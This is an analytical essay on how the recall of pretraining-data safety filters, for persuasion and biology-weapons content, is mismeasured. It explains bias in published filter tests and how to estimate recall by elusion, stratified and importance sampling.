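A detector that works on news may not work on advertisements. Meguellati and colleagues trained a small model on news articles and tested it on 165 sentences from Facebook advertisements in the 2022 Australian election. It correctly classified 59% of them as persuasive or neutral. About 56% of the sentences were persuasive, so calling every sentence persuasive would have worked almost as well. The same kind of model, trained on only 493 sentences from the advertisements, got 82% right. The two datasets had different labelling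 rules, which may explain some of the gap.

Transfer between news collections is easier. Afroz and colleagues took the reasoning examples they had developed on an older collection of English news and used them on the Indian articles. Macro F1 was 29% to 33%, compared with 32% to 36% for examples developed on the Indian articles themselves. On the older collection, the examples from the Indian articles did slightly better than those developed on that collection. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) finds large differences in vocabulary and persuasion strategies between propagandist and mainstream coverage of the war in Ukraine, and suggests that a model trained on one source may miss signals in another. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) reports that classifiers of political leaning fail badly on unfamiliar datasets.

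None of these studies tests a detector on novels, advice columns or sales pages. The film dialogue used by Khanna and colleagues is fiction, but a script has no narrator to point out a character's deception. Political advertisements are the closest to sales copy, though candidates and products are promoted differently. Gong and colleagues cite research on crowdfunding and charitable giving, whose texts might be a better starting point. It is hard to find even a near substitute for private advice, such as how to talk a brother into lending money. Existing work on manipulation also tends to use simulated conversations or debates instead of everyday questions, according to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026).

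A classifier's recall on news is weak evidence of its recall on novels, so a developer would need labelled examples from each genre that makes up a large part of the corpus. An average over all genres could hide a complete failure in one of them.

### From a benchmark to a corpus

Even for news, a classifier's recall may be lower on a real corpus than on a benchmark. One reason is that benchmarks contain far more persuasion. Half of the passages in the yes-or-no test were persuasive, and about half of the sentences in the Slavic corpus contain a technique. Precision falls when the target text is rarer, which limits how aggressively a filter can remove text.

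If GPT-4.1 Mini performed on a corpus as it did on news passages, it would catch 72% of target documents and wrongly flag 23% of the rest. If 3.95% of documents were target text, as in the first worked example, it would flag about a quarter of the corpus, and only 11% of the flagged documents would be target text. Few developers would accept so many false positives. Most would make the filter flag fewer documents, which would reduce recall below 72% by an amount that these benchmarks don't report. With a broad definition that covered 21% of documents, precision would rise to 45%, but the filter would remove a third of the corpus.

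Length causes a similar problem, because false alarms add up when a filter checks a document piece by piece, as they did for the novel. The human-written English passages in the yes-or-no test averaged 117 words, and the average document in the Marin corpus would split into about nine passages of that length. If 23% of harmless passages triggered false alarms and the errors were independent, the filter would remove about 90% of harmless documents, while its recall would look excellent. Checking each document whole avoids this, but makes a single manipulative page easier to miss.

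The labels also differ from what a filter needs. Nearly all of these benchmarks mark text that uses a technique, whereas a filter may also have to find text that explains or depicts one. A detector that ignored a neutrally written sales manual would be correct under such a benchmark's rules. The earlier example had a corpus with 2 million documents that use techniques, 400,000 that depict them and 100,000 that explain them. If a detector caught 80% of the first kind and none of the others, its recall would be 80% on a benchmark but 64% across all three kinds. Real detectors would catch some manuals, because manuals quote examples, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

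### The cost of using a stronger model

A developer could try to avoid some of these errors by having a strong language model read the entire corpus. In the tests by Afroz and colleagues, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model took about 6 seconds per text, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 12. At 6 seconds each, reading the 16.4 billion documents left in the Marin corpus after deduplication one at a time would take about 3,100 years. A real system would take less time because it would process many documents at once and wouldn't write out its reasoning.

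Computation gives a fairer comparison. By a common approximation, reading a token takes 2 arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, and training on it takes 6. Reading the 23.1 trillion tokens in the deduplicated corpus once with a 24-billion-parameter model would take about as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them. It would add about 3% to the computation needed to train a 240-billion-parameter model on the same corpus. A medium-sized classifier is therefore practical for a large laboratory but not for most academic experiments. Commercial models would be expensive for almost anyone. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, a single pass would cost $23 million.

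A cascade uses less compute because a small classifier screens everything and a larger model reviews only what it flags. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) gives an idea of the benefit, although its detectors look for signs that a chatbot's replies could harm people psychologically. On one set of conversations, a simple linear model had a precision of 66%, a language model 88% and a cascade 97%. On a larger set, precision was 38% for the linear model and 76% for the cascade. The researchers couldn't estimate recall because they had checked only the replies that the detectors flagged. The results therefore don't measure the main risk of a cascade, which is that the larger model never reviews target text that the small classifier misses. If the first stage catches 70% of target text, the second can make the filter more precise but can't raise recall above 70%.

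The small classifier therefore has to be good, and it can do about as well as a large model on familiar text. Creanga and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa V3 Large, which takes little compute to run, on a few hundred news articles. Its F1 was 63.2%, compared with 63.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Modzelewski and colleagues cite earlier research in which small fine-tuned models did poorly on unfamiliar data, while large language models did much better. A developer could have a large model label examples from every genre and train the small one on those. The small model would also learn the large one's mistakes, so somebody would still have to check the labels for novels, advice and sales copy against human judgement.

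## Why can a filter's reported recall be too high?

A filter's reported recall can be far higher than its recall on the corpus, because the test may consist of documents that the filter was bound to catch. Two safety filters published in August 2025 show how this happens. Their developers, unlike most, described the tests in enough detail for a reader to redo some of the arithmetic.

### A blocklist with 98% recall

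O'Brien and colleagues wanted to stop models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in, they used the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and gene editing. The developers of WMDP-Bio also supplied 66,360 papers on general biology and 24,453 scientific papers that contain the knowledge covered by the questions. Those 24,453 papers are the target text here.

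The filter's first stage was a blocklist of technical terms. The team gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and prompted it to list terms that would be rare or absent outside the scientific literature. In a second pass, the model checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "phlebovirus" and "hemadsorption", and the filter flagged any document with at least two of them.

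The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It was applied only to documents the blocklist had flagged, to return harmless ones to the training data. The threshold was very low (0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a document was returned only if the classifier rated every part of it as almost certainly harmless. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weak version did the same for most of training and used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, a mixture with more scientific and instructional text.

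The team tested the blocklist on two sets of documents that it had kept out of the training data.

| Test set | Target documents | Harmless documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 9,782 | 12,884 | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents | 10,809 | 19,521 | 44.02% | 98.21% |

O'Brien and colleagues concluded from these results that the filter probably removes the vast majority of target documents, and they kept that conclusion in the version they published at a machine-learning conference in 2026.

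The second test added 1,027 target documents and 6,637 harmless ones from the web, with labels from Llama. The team had drawn these documents from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist couldn't miss any of them. Most of a pretraining corpus is web text, so this test looks like the more important one.

The paper doesn't state this consequence, but the published counts confirm it. A recall of 98.02% on the first set means that the blocklist caught 9,588 of 9,782 target documents. If it also caught all 1,027 target documents from the web, the total is 10,615 out of 10,809, or 98.21%, which is the reported figure. The two precision figures imply about 6,860 false alarms in the first test and 13,500 in the second. The difference, about 6,640, is almost exactly the number of harmless web documents added. The blocklist therefore flagged every web document in the test, harmful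 or not, because web documents were included only if the blocklist had flagged them.

The test therefore provides no information about the web documents that the blocklist passed. Of the 409,935,485 documents in the pretraining corpus, 91.58% (about 375 million) went into training without further review. If only 0.1% of those contained target text, the filter missed about 375,000 documents.

The same data allow a rough guess at the effect on recall. Llama labelled 11.4% of about 75,000 flagged web documents as target text. If those documents were typical of everything the blocklist flagged, it flagged about 3.9 million target documents in the pretraining corpus. The table shows how recall would then depend on the elusion rate, which nobody measured.

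| Elusion rate | Target documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.019% | 72,000 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 375,000 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 1.9 million | 68% |
| 1% | 3.8 million | 51% |

The blocklist can achieve the reported recall on web text only if no more than about one in 5,200 of the documents it passes contains target text. That is possible for a subject with such a distinctive vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure their filters' accuracy on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They did read some of the removed documents and found likely false alarms, such as an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

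The 98.02% recall on scientific papers was measured on a narrow range of text. The test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. Three quarters of the target documents in the test were rewrites, in which a Llama model had turned each paper into an article, a lecture and an exam. The team added them because it feared that a classifier trained only on papers would do badly on other kinds of text. But it instructed the model to keep all the technical terminology in the articles and lectures. A journalist or forum user explaining the same findings in everyday words would use far fewer of the blocklist's terms.

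### A higher score and a worse filter

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they used a language model to write some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models.

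The team compared six classification methods, ranging from a search for the names of dangerous things to language models given written rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the rules, did best with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. These scores imply high recall, 92% and 89% respectively, even if every error was a miss.

The small model scanned the corpus because running Sonnet on all of it would have cost too much. One version of the filter then used Sonnet as a second step. Based on the test scores, this should have improved the filter. But the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data.

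The small model did better alone. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the advantage over guessing. The team found no significant loss on its tests of harmless abilities.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the two-step filter failed. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test, and the definition of harm may have nuances that a classifier learns more easily from examples than from a prompt. Both are plausible. An answer to an exam question is short and stays on topic, while a web document may be a long report with one relevant page. If Sonnet only reviewed what the small model had flagged, as in the cascades described earlier, it may have returned the documents the model learned most from to the training data. Chance may also have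 contributed, because the best filter changed accuracy by only 2.9 points, and each score had an uncertainty of about 0.4.

The test's harmful documents were answers to questions from WMDP, the benchmark the team later used to measure what the trained models knew. Most filter tests lack this advantage. Even with it, the classifier with the higher F1 made the worse filter.

### Three faults that medicine already knows

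Medical researchers have named the faults in these tests, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review by Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), describes how each one distorts a test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall.

**Testing only on flagged text** is a form of verification bias. In medicine, this bias occurs when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first result was positive, so they rarely discover what the first test missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have the disease. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients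 are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have the disease, so the scan's real sensitivity is about 57%. That correction depends on only five known misses, and in the paper's simulations, such corrections were unreliable when few misses were known.

The bias is complete when only the cases that a test flags are checked. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found that in two of the three studies it reviewed, only people who had failed the police officers' examination received toxicology tests. The blocklist test on web documents had the same problem.

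A developer can avoid overestimating recall by finding test documents without the filter's help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) took useful factual pages from the top five search results and traced them through its data selection. Of these pages, 35% survived selection, 24% were in the raw corpus but were discarded, and 41% were never in it. Selection therefore kept about 59% of those in the raw corpus. The aim here was to keep such pages, whereas a safety filter should remove its targets, but the method would work for either. Its main weakness is that a search engine favours prominent pages, which may be easier for a filter to recognise.

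**Testing on easy or synthetic examples** leads to what doctors call spectrum bias. When studies recruit known patients and healthy volunteers separately, the patients tend to be unusually ill and the volunteers unusually well, so the test looks more accurate than it is. Pavlou and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of scans for ruptured breast implants, in which the measure of accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in those of women without symptoms.

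Whole scientific papers about dangerous viruses are easy for a filter to catch, just as very ill patients are easy to diagnose. Many real documents contain only a little target text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not. About 23% of documents had no medical tokens, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and the remaining 40% or so had some medical tokens but no more than a tenth. Some of these labels are surely wrong, and a stray medical word teaches a model very little. Still, a test made up of medical papers would include no documents from that 40%.

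**Using one model family to write, label and filter text** makes the test and the filter likely to share mistakes. Pavlou and colleagues warn about two versions of this problem in medical testing. The definitive test may err on the same patients as the test under study, or it may include the test under study. Either can inflate sensitivity, the equivalent of recall.

In the biology project, Llama models listed the blocklist terms, rewrote the papers and labelled the web documents. They wrote or labelled 77% of the target documents in the larger test set. If Llama didn't recognise some kind of dangerous text, it would leave the relevant terms off the blocklist and label the document harmless, so the test would count the miss as a correct decision. In the weapons project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the documents and then ranked first at classifying them. It may have been the best classifier, but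 the test couldn't separate skill from familiarity with its own writing.

One partial remedy is to use a judge from another model family. For example, *SciToT* (2026), a collection of vaguely remembered descriptions of scientific papers, used a Gemma model from Google to check its model-generated descriptions and reported how well the judge agreed with human annotators. The human comparison matters more, because different model families learn from much the same web text and may well share blind spots.

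### Strict filtering still worked for biology

A filter can work well even if its recall was measured poorly. O'Brien and colleagues argue that their filter's recall must have been high enough, because the filtered models scored so low on questions about the material it was meant to remove. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them in two ways. In one test, the model picked from a list of four answers. In the other, the team never showed the model the four answers together, and counted the one it gave the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

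| Filter | Choosing among four answers | Answers scored separately | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the second test, both filtered models scored close to chance, and neither filter harmed general performance much. The filtered models also stayed behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of target papers. That result is harder to interpret because *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one by rescaling its weights without changing its answers.

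In a blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the training data did so little damage. This led them to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The argument is strong for their subject, where the purpose of a filter is to keep knowledge out of a model. If the model does no better than guessing, the documents the filter missed can't have taught it much of what the questions cover.

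The collection of target papers that supplied the blocklist terms also included source papers for the WMDP-Bio questions. The questions therefore concentrate on the part of biology where the filter should be strongest. If the collection lacked a branch of the subject, the filter could miss material from that branch and the questions would not reveal the gap.

The multiple-choice results are also hard to interpret. The model trained with the strong filter kept 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing, and the one trained with the weak filter kept 50%. The team had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer without reading the question, but some of the remaining advantage may still come from clever guessing. The rest could come from harmless biology or from text the filter missed.

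Later work hasn't settled how much the misses matter. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, didn't vary the quality of its classifier. It lists parts of the subject that the filter misses among the open questions.

A persuasion filter couldn't be as strict as the blocklist. By Llama's labels, the blocklist removed almost eight harmless web documents for each target document. That was tolerable because the target documents it caught were only about 1% of the corpus. If 3.95% of a corpus were persuasion text, as in the first worked example, a filter with the same precision would have to remove about 35% of all documents to catch all of it. If the share were 21%, as under the broad definition, the filter would have to remove more documents than the corpus contains. The developer would have to raise the threshold until the filter missed a good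 deal of persuasion text, and would then need to measure how much it missed.

### Why persuasion makes the faults worse

A developer could build a persuasion blocklist the same way as the biology one, by asking a language model to list technical terms, such as "foot-in-the-door" and "loss aversion", from sales manuals and psychology textbooks. If the developer tested the blocklist on other manuals and textbooks, it might well catch 98% of them.

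The blocklist's recall on a corpus could be much lower. In the earlier example, 100,000 documents explained techniques, 2 million used them and 400,000 depicted them. If the blocklist flagged 98% of the first group, 5% of the second and 2% of the third, it would catch 206,000 of the 2.5 million target documents, a recall of 8%. If the developer then added web documents to the test, but only ones the blocklist had flagged, the reported recall would rise slightly above 98%.

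Even a diffuse subject usually has some characteristic words that a keyword filter can search for. *Alignment Pretraining* used handwritten keyword rules to remove text about AI, which appears in novels and news as well as in research. The rules favored high recall over avoiding false alarms, and they flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The paper describes this approach as unsuitable for production models. Keyword rules can find text about AI because it generally mentions AI or robots at some point, but they can miss persuasive text that never mentions persuasion.

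Synthetic examples are likely to inflate recall more than human-written ones, because a language model asked for manipulative text will probably produce standard examples such as countdown timers, flattery and threats. In tests by Modzelewski and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini caught every persuasive passage in most of the sets that language models had written freely, but far fewer of the human-written and deliberately subtle passages. A developer who tested only on freely generated passages could report a recall of 100%.

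Relying on one model family may be the hardest fault to correct. Biology had thousands of papers selected by experts, but persuasion has no comparable collection covering fiction, advice and sales copy, so a developer may be tempted to have a language model supply all the labels. A model trained with human feedback to write confident, detailed answers might label confident, detailed prose as neutral. If the same model or another from its family also did the filtering, that prose would stay in the corpus and the audit would record no miss. Some of it should stay, since a filter can't remove all clear writing, but the developer ought to make that choice knowingly.

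Some of the problem may also remain no matter how good the test is. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Persuasion is probably one of them, because understanding almost any conversation involves knowing how people react to what others say.

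Persuasion filters are easier to audit than biology filters in one respect, because the target text is much more common. Even a modest random sample of the documents the filter passed should contain enough of it to show whether the reported recall is badly wrong.

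## How can recall be estimated by sampling the corpus?

An auditor can estimate a filter's recall by labelling a few thousand documents, and this number is nearly the same whether the corpus holds ten million documents or ten billion. The auditor draws two random samples, one from the documents the filter flagged and one from those it passed. We assume for now that every label is correct, although a few wrong labels can change the estimate a lot when the target content is rare.

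### Two samples and one formula

The filter in the worked example flagged 500,000 of 10 million documents and passed the other 9.5 million. Suppose an auditor who knows only these two counts labels 400 random flagged documents and finds that 240 are target text, a precision of 60%. The auditor then labels 2,000 random passed documents and finds 20, an elusion rate of 1%. The recall formula from the first section then gives:

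recall = (500,000 × 60%) / (500,000 × 60% + 9,500,000 × 1%) = 300,000 / 395,000 = 76%

Each of the 20 missed documents in the sample represents 4,750 documents in the corpus, so the recall estimate depends heavily on how many the sample happens to contain. The exact 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is 0.61% to 1.54%. A sample of 2,000 would contain 20 or more target documents only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.61%, and 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 1.54%. With precision held at 60%, this interval puts recall between about 67% and 84%.

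The precision estimate is uncertain too, but it adds much less to the uncertainty in recall. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) derives an interval that accounts for sampling error in both the flagged and passed samples. In the example, this interval runs from 67% to 83%, and the flagged sample contributes only about 3% of the variance. The auditor should therefore use most of the labels on passed documents. By the paper's formula, the best division of 2,400 labels is about 180 flagged and 2,220 passed, though 400 and 2,000 is nearly as good. With an even split, the interval would widen to 64–85%.

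If none of the 2,000 passed documents in the sample is target text, the recall estimate is 100%, but the elusion rate could still be slightly above zero. If the rate were 0.15%, a sample of this size would contain no target text 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.15% and, if precision is 60%, that recall is at least about 95%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of n documents contains no target text, the 95% upper limit on the elusion rate is 3/n.

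### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare the missed text is. The table shows how many passed documents an auditor would have to label to expect 20 misses at different prevalences, with recall fixed at 76% and the false alarm rate at 2.1%, as in the example.

| Prevalence | Target documents missed | Elusion rate | Passed documents to label |
|---|---|---|---|
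| 21% | 505,000 | 6.1% | 330 |
| 3.95% | 95,000 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 0.395% | 9,500 | 0.097% | 21,000 |
| 0.0395% | 950 | 0.0097% | 206,000 |

If the biology blocklist really had its reported recall of 98% on web text, an auditor would have to label over 100,000 passed documents to find 20 misses. High recall, like low prevalence, leaves fewer misses to find.

An estimate based on twenty misses is still rough. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu's account of how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, says that keeping the relative error to 20% or less takes roughly 100 positive labels. In the example, that means labelling 10,000 passed documents, which would narrow the interval for recall to about 72% to 80%. Shang and colleagues needed 307 flagged emails and 4,410 passed ones to measure the recall of a Yahoo Mail classifier to within 5 points. The classifier had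 a precision of 79% and a recall of 67%.

An auditor can also start from a recall goal and work out how many documents to label. Suppose a developer wants to show that recall is at least 70%. If the filter caught 300,000 target documents, it can have missed at most 128,600, an elusion rate of 1.35%. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of about 4,100 passed documents would typically give an upper limit below 1.35%. Showing that recall is at least 75% would take about 144,000 documents, because the true recall of 76% is so close to the goal. Developers should probably choose the goal before drawing the sample, with the label budget in mind.

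### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have sampled passed documents for years and call this the elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents. With hundreds of thousands of emails to search, lawyers often rely on keywords or classifiers. They check the search by sampling the documents it did not select. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) say in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that elusion has mostly been used in the law.

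One such test was done in the 2023 case Deal Genius v. O2COOL. The search had left out 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 of them contained two relevant ones, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. That suggests the search missed about 490 relevant documents, but the exact interval runs from about 60 to 1,780. How serious those misses are depends on how many relevant documents the search found.

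*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, compares two searches that each leave 100,000 documents behind. In both cases, reviewers find five relevant documents in a sample of 383 from those left behind, so the search has probably missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. Recall is then between 91% and 99% if the search found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it found 4,000.

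The usual sample size in law is partly a habit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence when the rate is near 50%. The margin is narrower for an elusion rate of 1%, but as the example shows, an error of even half a percentage point in either direction can change recall by nearly ten points.

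Lawyers sometimes skip sampling the documents a search found and count them all as relevant. In the filter example, that would raise the recall estimate from 76% to 84%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too.

Repeated testing can make recall look higher than it is. A legal team may estimate recall after each batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that true recall then falls short of the target on average, because the team is more likely to stop when the sample happens to overestimate recall. In their simplest case, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, average recall at the stopping point is about 45%. A developer who keeps lowering a filter's threshold until one labelled sample shows 80% recall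 makes the same mistake. Estimating the final filter's recall requires a fresh labelled sample.

Courts have begun to expect numbers like these. Hunton, a law firm, describes a ruling that an elusion test was a reasonable and proportional way to check keywords both sides had agreed on. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports that in 2024 a court handling passengers' lawsuits against Uber required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to set a percentage for either. AI developers face no comparable demand to report such numbers for their safety filters.

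### Why simple intervals fail

The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It works poorly for recall when the passed sample contains few misses. With two misses in 2,000, estimated recall in the example would be 97%, and the textbook interval would run from 93% to 101%. The exact limits for the elusion rate give a recall interval of about 90% to 99.6%, most of which lies below the estimate. With no misses, the textbook standard error for the elusion rate is zero, so the recall interval shrinks to exactly 100%.

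*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) tested nine kinds of interval on simulated searches. In a set modelled on legal review, where relevant documents are rare, the textbook 95% interval contained the true recall 86% of the time. A cruder interval did so only 70% of the time. It treats recall as a simple proportion of the relevant documents in the sample, as if the auditor had sampled flagged and passed documents at the same rate.

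Webber also recalculated the results of a 2009 search competition. One team's estimated recall was 86.5%, with a textbook interval of 83% to 90%, but the better interval was 62% to 88%. For another team, the textbook method gave an upper limit of 107%.

The estimate itself can be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25% and 3% of the unretrieved documents are relevant. The auditor labels 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents. The average estimate is 31%, because a sample with too few misses raises the estimate more than a sample with too many lowers it. This gives developers who audit their own filters a reason to keep samples small. In the filter example, a developer who labelled only 50 passed documents would have a 60% chance of finding no misses and reporting a recall of 100%.

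The method that Webber recommends takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer:

1. For the flagged documents, work out which totals of target text are plausible given the sample, starting from a weak assumption that counts as half a target document and half a harmless one. (The result is a beta-binomial distribution.)
2. Do the same for the passed documents.
3. Draw one plausible total from each and calculate recall.
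4. Repeat this 40,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This interval contained the true recall 95% of the time in all three of Webber's sets of simulations. With 20 misses in the passed sample, it gives almost the same range as the simpler calculations above. It is most useful when there are few misses or when the auditor has divided the corpus into many parts.

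### Sampling by score

Most documents that pass the filter have very low classifier scores, and labelling them mostly confirms that they are harmless. An auditor can save labels by dividing these documents into bands (strata) by score, sampling each band separately and adding up the results. Suppose the auditor splits 2,000 labels among three bands.

| Score band | Passed documents | Labelled | Target text found | Estimated misses | Documents each find stands for |
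|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 200,000 | 300 | 75 (25%) | 50,000 | 667 |
| Middle | 1,300,000 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 26,000 | 2,600 |
| Low | 8,000,000 | 1,200 | 3 (0.25%) | 20,000 | 6,667 |
| Total | 9,500,000 | 2,000 | 88 | 96,000 | |

Estimated recall is again 76%. But the auditor has found 88 missed documents instead of about 20, and the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 15,000 instead of 21,000. A simple random sample would need about twice as many labels to match that standard error.

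The scores don't have to be accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that the estimate is valid because the auditor samples at random within each band and weights each band by its size. If the scores are poor, the bands save fewer labels but don't bias the result. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) illustrates the benefit for a rare topic. The researchers measured how well a classifier found paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with companies. When they repeatedly drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

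How the labels are divided between bands matters a lot. The next table uses the same three bands and rates of target text.

| How the auditor divides 2,000 labels | Just below | Middle | Low | Standard error of the number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to band size | 42 | 274 | 1,684 | 19,800 |
| Equally | 667 | 667 | 666 | 17,300 |
| As in the example | 300 | 500 | 1,200 | 15,000 |
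| Mostly to higher scores | 950 | 950 | 100 | 40,500 |

The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, gives each band labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, √(r(1 − r)), where r is the share of target text in the band. Here that would be about 260, 545 and 1,195 labels. The auditor doesn't know r in advance and has to estimate it from a small pilot sample.

Equal allocation does better than proportional allocation here, but Choi and colleagues found the opposite when they estimated a language model's accuracy on exam questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points with equal allocation and 2.5 points with proportional allocation, because most of the model's answers fell into a few confidence bands and equal allocation wasted labels on nearly empty bands. A filter's misses may be more concentrated just below the threshold, but confirming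 this would require a pilot.

The last row of the table shows how this method can go badly wrong when most of the labels go to high-scoring documents, where it seems sensible to look for misses. With only 100 labels in the low band, each target document found there represents 80,000 documents. If 0.25% of the low band is target documents, the auditor has a 78% chance of finding none and will then estimate recall at about 80%. Finding one lowers the estimate to 66%, and finding two lowers it to 56%, so a single document affects the estimate more than the other 1,900 labels combined.

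Even in the better design, the three documents from the low band account for about 60% of the variance. Finding three misses in 1,200 documents is compatible with about 4,000 to 58,000 misses in that band, and this range alone would move recall from 79% to 69%. Liu describes the same problem at YouTube. In a simulated example with 1,000 samples, the samples with no violations in the lowest-risk group had standard errors that were on average 40% too small. An auditor who finds no misses in a large band should report the upper limit for that band instead of counting its misses as zero.

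Labeling documents in the low-score band matters especially for persuasion, because a long, otherwise harmless story with one manipulative page may well get a low score. Only labels in that band can reveal such documents.

Dividing documents into score bands requires scores, and some pipelines don't score documents that pass a keyword search. The auditor could score a random million of the passed documents instead of the entire corpus. At an elusion rate of 1%, that sample would contain about 10,000 misses, so using it would add very little error. At 1,350 tokens per document and a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, a language model could score the sample for about $1,350. People would then label a few thousand documents from the resulting bands.

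### Importance sampling

With score bands, two documents with nearly the same score can have very different chances of selection if a boundary falls between them. Importance sampling avoids this by giving each document its own chance of selection. If q is the chance that a single draw picks a particular document, and the auditor makes n draws, each target document drawn counts as 1/(nq) documents. A document with ten times the chance of selection counts for a tenth as much, so sampling high-scoring documents more often doesn't bias the estimated total.

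Liu derives a simple rule that makes each document's chance of being drawn proportional to the square root of the share of target text at its score. Under this rule, the auditor draws documents with a 25% chance of being target text 10 times as often as those with a 0.25% chance, although the former are 100 times as likely to be target text. For the three bands above, the rule would divide 2,000 draws into about 290, 540 and 1,170.

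YouTube estimates the share of violations at each score from earlier samples. If an earlier sample found none in the lowest group, the rule would give that group no chance of selection, and YouTube would never discover the mistake in later audits. Liu's remedy is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample at random, regardless of score. If a filter audit drew 20% that way, no document could count for more than five times what it would in a simple random sample. With 2,000 draws, one document could still represent up to about 24,000. By combining weighted draws with score groups, YouTube more than tripled the number of violations in its samples and cut the width of its intervals by over 30%.

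*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a similar combination. The method divides the data into groups and gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, it samples the cases most likely to be errors more often and gives them less weight to compensate. The table shows how many randomly chosen labels were needed to match one label chosen this way in some of the tests.

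| Data | Labels | Groups only | Weighted draws only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own data, 0.44% errors | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| The same | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Breast cancer records, 2.5% errors | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits, 3.8% errors | 80 | not given | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The combination usually beat random sampling by a wide margin, but it didn't always beat weighted draws alone. In the breast cancer test, the scores were a poor guide to errors and weighted draws alone did slightly worse than random sampling, which shows why groups are useful.

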